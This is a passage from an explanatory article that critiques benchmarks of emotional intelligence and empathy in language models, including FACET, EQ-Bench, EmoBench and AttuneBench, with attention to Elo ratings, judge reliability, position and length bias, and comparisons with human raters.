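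The overall rating also obscures one of GPT-5's strengths. Its English replies ranked second of nine models for emotion regulation, which covers practical coping advice. They ranked last for natural expression and for matching the user's tone. Someone who wants help with a decision might prefer GPT-5 to several models with higher overall ratings.

An Elo rating is relative, so it shows only how a model does against the others in the pool. Under the standard formula,

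chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

FACET's ratings imply that GPT-5 should beat Kimi K2 in 10% of Chinese comparisons and 14% of English ones, but it won 12% and 1%. These predictions are rough because the formula behind them ignores the margin of each win, which FACET's related method counts. Still, the English gap is large enough that a tester should publish win rates for each pair as well as ratings.

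### Hidden emotions in English

No model got more than 38.3% of the hidden-emotion items right in English. GPT-5 scored 32%, compared with 58% in Chinese, and Kimi K2 scored only 23%, though its English replies had the highest rating. Lv and colleagues call hidden emotion a bottleneck for every model. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction.

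Models may well miss veiled hostility, but the labels could also explain part of the drop in English. The researchers chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese emotional expression. They checked the English version by translating it back into Chinese, which shows that the stories kept their meaning but not that English speakers would call the hidden emotion "aversion". Giving the 60 items to a group of English speakers would settle this, because an average of 40% would mean the problem was in the test.

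With only 60 items, Gemini's score of 38% on hidden emotions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so its lead over Claude (33%) and GPT-5 (32%) may be chance.

### EQ-Bench and EmoBench

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench originally scored answers against a key, but now uses a judge. In the 2023 version, which adapted the format of the SECEU, the model rated how strongly characters in a written dialogue felt several emotions. Its scores correlated strongly with scores on general reasoning benchmarks, so it was unclear whether the test measured anything specific to emotions.

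The third version of EQ-Bench, from 2025, has 45 difficult scenarios, such as a relationship conflict or tension at work. In the role-plays, the model writes what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, most scenarios use prompts written in advance for three turns. In these scenarios, the simulated user's second message is the same whether the model's first reply was kind or insulting, so they cannot show how a model recovers from upsetting someone.

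EQ-Bench's default judge is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scores transcripts in two ways. In the first, it grades each transcript on a rubric, and the grades are converted to a score from 0 to 100. This costs about $1.50 per run and suits a tester with only one model, but it doesn't distinguish well between the best models. In the second, it compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight and whether the reply validates or challenges the person appropriately. This costs $10 to $20 and distinguishes between models much better. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, a single judge may be biased, and the test is not meant to provide an absolute definition of emotional intelligence.

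*EmoBench* still uses an answer key. Its 400 handwritten questions, in English and Chinese, are divided into emotional understanding (what someone feels and why) and emotional application (which response to a dilemma would work best). Unlike FACET and EQ-Bench, it also compares models with people, and in 2024 the best model scored below the average person.

These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. EmoBench compared humans with models that are now more than two years old, and its questions have been public since then, so a high score today might partly reflect memorization. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first on EQ-Bench with a rating of 1586, but it lists only two models for that test, both from xAI and one point apart. Ratings from different pools cannot be compared, so Grok's 1586 on EQ-Bench does not mean that it writes better replies than Kimi K2, which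 has a rating of 1263 on FACET.

### Asking the person who was in the conversation

Lv and colleagues write that the success of an emotional conversation depends on how the receiver perceives it, and conclude that users find formulaic sympathy inauthentic. But no receiver rated the replies in their ranking. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted.

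For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between 11 American adults and chatbots whose names the participants did not know. The participants then went through their conversations turn by turn, marking what they had felt and comparing three replies: the chatbot's original, a second it wrote after being told what they had wanted, and one they wrote themselves. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations and predicted the participants' answers.

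The models were about equally poor at predicting which emotions a participant had marked. Ten of the eleven had F1 scores of .133 to .141, where 1 is a perfect match. They differed much more in predicting which of two replies a participant had preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 64.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The two Opus models that did best on this task were the worst at yes-or-no questions about what participants wanted from a reply, a difference that a single score for emotional intelligence would have hidden.

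Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to FACET's judge, ranked the three replies in an order almost unrelated to the participants' own rankings (a rank correlation of −.015, where 1 is full agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a successor to EQ-Bench's judge, did no better (−.030). The comparison is a little unfair to both models, because each participant wrote one of the three replies and may have favoured it. FACET's judge also had detailed criteria from psychologists. Still, the result is a poor sign for any test that relies on such a model to decide which reply a person would want.

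Human outsiders also struggle to predict participants' preferences. Three people tried on seven of the conversations and got between 50% and 72% right, so an expert panel is not a perfect substitute for the user either.

AttuneBench had only 11 participants, so some of its findings may reflect the particular people who took part. For example, models matched the feelings of participants with mental health diagnoses less well than those of the others (.202 compared with .310 on a version of the emotion score that gives credit for near misses). This gap could matter a great deal for chatbots that offer emotional support, but it comes from comparing five people with six.

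### Do test scores predict how empathic replies seem?

*Assessing Empathy Capability in Large Language Models* (2025) compared five chatbots with a group of young adults. Both replied to written scenarios, and other people scored the replies for cognitive and emotional empathy. The chatbots generally scored higher than the young adults. ChatGPT-4 scored highest, followed by ChatGPT-3.5 and then three Chinese chatbots.

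The study describes the chatbots' empathy as "superior and balanced". "Superior" is a fair description of these replies as judged by these raters, though "emotional empathy" here can only mean emotion that readers found in the text. "Balanced" refers partly to the chatbots' steadier scores across scenarios, which are not obviously a virtue. A friend who is very warm about a bereavement and brief about a missed bus is using good judgement, while a chatbot trained to sound caring may respond to both in the same way.

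ChatGPT-3.5 came second, and its replies seemed more empathic than people's. But when Schaaff and colleagues gave the IRI to a version of the same chatbot, its empathic concern score was far below people's. The two teams may have used different releases, but a low questionnaire score evidently doesn't mean that a model's replies will seem cold.

For ability tests the answer is less clear. As a group, Schlegel and colleagues' models beat people at choosing responses, and the chatbots in this study beat people at writing them. Neither result shows that models with higher test scores write better replies. FACET suggests that they often don't, but its judge was a model. AttuneBench also used a model to judge the drafts, and that model's verdicts correlated only weakly with the other measures (.25 at most).

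In a direct study, researchers would give many models the STEM or the management part of the GECo, have people rate the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them, and correlate the test scores with the ratings. If the true correlation is .5, the researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Six or nine models would be far too few, and running the same models more times would not help.

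### What a model judge rewards

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts'. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a judge to decide whether models showed particular helpful or harmful behaviours in simulated conversations. Experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (.833 − .5)/(1 − .5) = .67.

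Lv and colleagues tested seven possible judges against three psychologists. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more than Gemini overall (.665 compared with .641), but the team chose Gemini because it was steadier and did best on natural expression. Gemini's kappa on natural expression was still only .57, so if chance agreement was again 50%, it differed from the psychologists in about one comparison in five. Natural expression was also one of GPT-5's worst areas when it was the model being judged, so its low ranking depends partly on the least reliable verdicts.

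Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, a known problem that the two tests correct for differently. EQ-Bench cuts replies short before the judge compares them, which could remove the best part of a long one. FACET reduces the margin of a winning English reply by one level if it is 300 to 480 words long, and a longer reply must be much better to win at all. FACET's instructions also favour casual language and penalise lists in some categories. These preferences are reasonable, but they are design choices, and a model like GPT-5 that tends to offer menus of solutions will lose under them. A tester could measure their effect by asking every model for at most 150 words of plain prose and repeating the comparison.

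The order of the replies can affect a judge's choice more than their content does. RP-Bench, a community test of fictional role-play, ran 168 comparisons twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time, and the judge's choice changed in 64% of them. A judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so this one was often choosing by position. RP-Bench's judges also ranked models quite differently from the 338 people who voted, though those voters wanted an engaging story, not comfort. FACET handles order properly by running every comparison in both orders.

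Judges may also favour writing like their own. Gemini was both a judge and a contestant in FACET, but it was not shown the models' names and came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so any favouritism was not enough to put it first. In the sample output in EQ-Bench's documentation, Mistral Medium 3 is the judge and also takes first place, ahead of an older Mistral model. A tester can avoid this problem by using a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison.

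Model judges are even weaker at assessing speech. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) found that they agreed with people about the general quality of spoken replies but were unreliable on finer details of vocal expression, which can affect whether "I'm so sorry" sounds sincere.

Pairwise ratings at least avoid the ceiling that makes the LEAS useless for current models, since one reply can always beat another. But one reply wins even when both are excellent or both are harmful, so a rising rating shows that a model is doing better against other models and not whether it is good enough to rely on.

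### When a human test is the better choice

A human test is still the right choice for comparing a model with people. For example, the GECo can support the claim that a model is better than 97% of a group of British and American adults at choosing how to handle conflict at work, because those adults answered the same items. FACET can't support a claim like this because it has no answers from people who took its items.

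Human ability tests are also better for tracking models over several years. Anyone with the key can score the STEU the same way in 2030, but an EQ-Bench rating depends on Claude Sonnet 3.7 still being available and on which other models are in the pool. The tester would need to keep some reworded items private to guard against contamination.

A human test can also help show whether models and people find the same items hard, because years of research have shown which items are difficult for people and which answer keys are doubtful. This applies only to ability tests. The TEQ and the IRI also have extensive human data, but their scores do not mean the same thing for a model.

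Someone choosing a chatbot to answer upset customers should collect real customer messages, have each candidate chatbot reply, and ask people like those customers which replies they would rather have received. They don't need an empathy or emotional intelligence test to make this choice.
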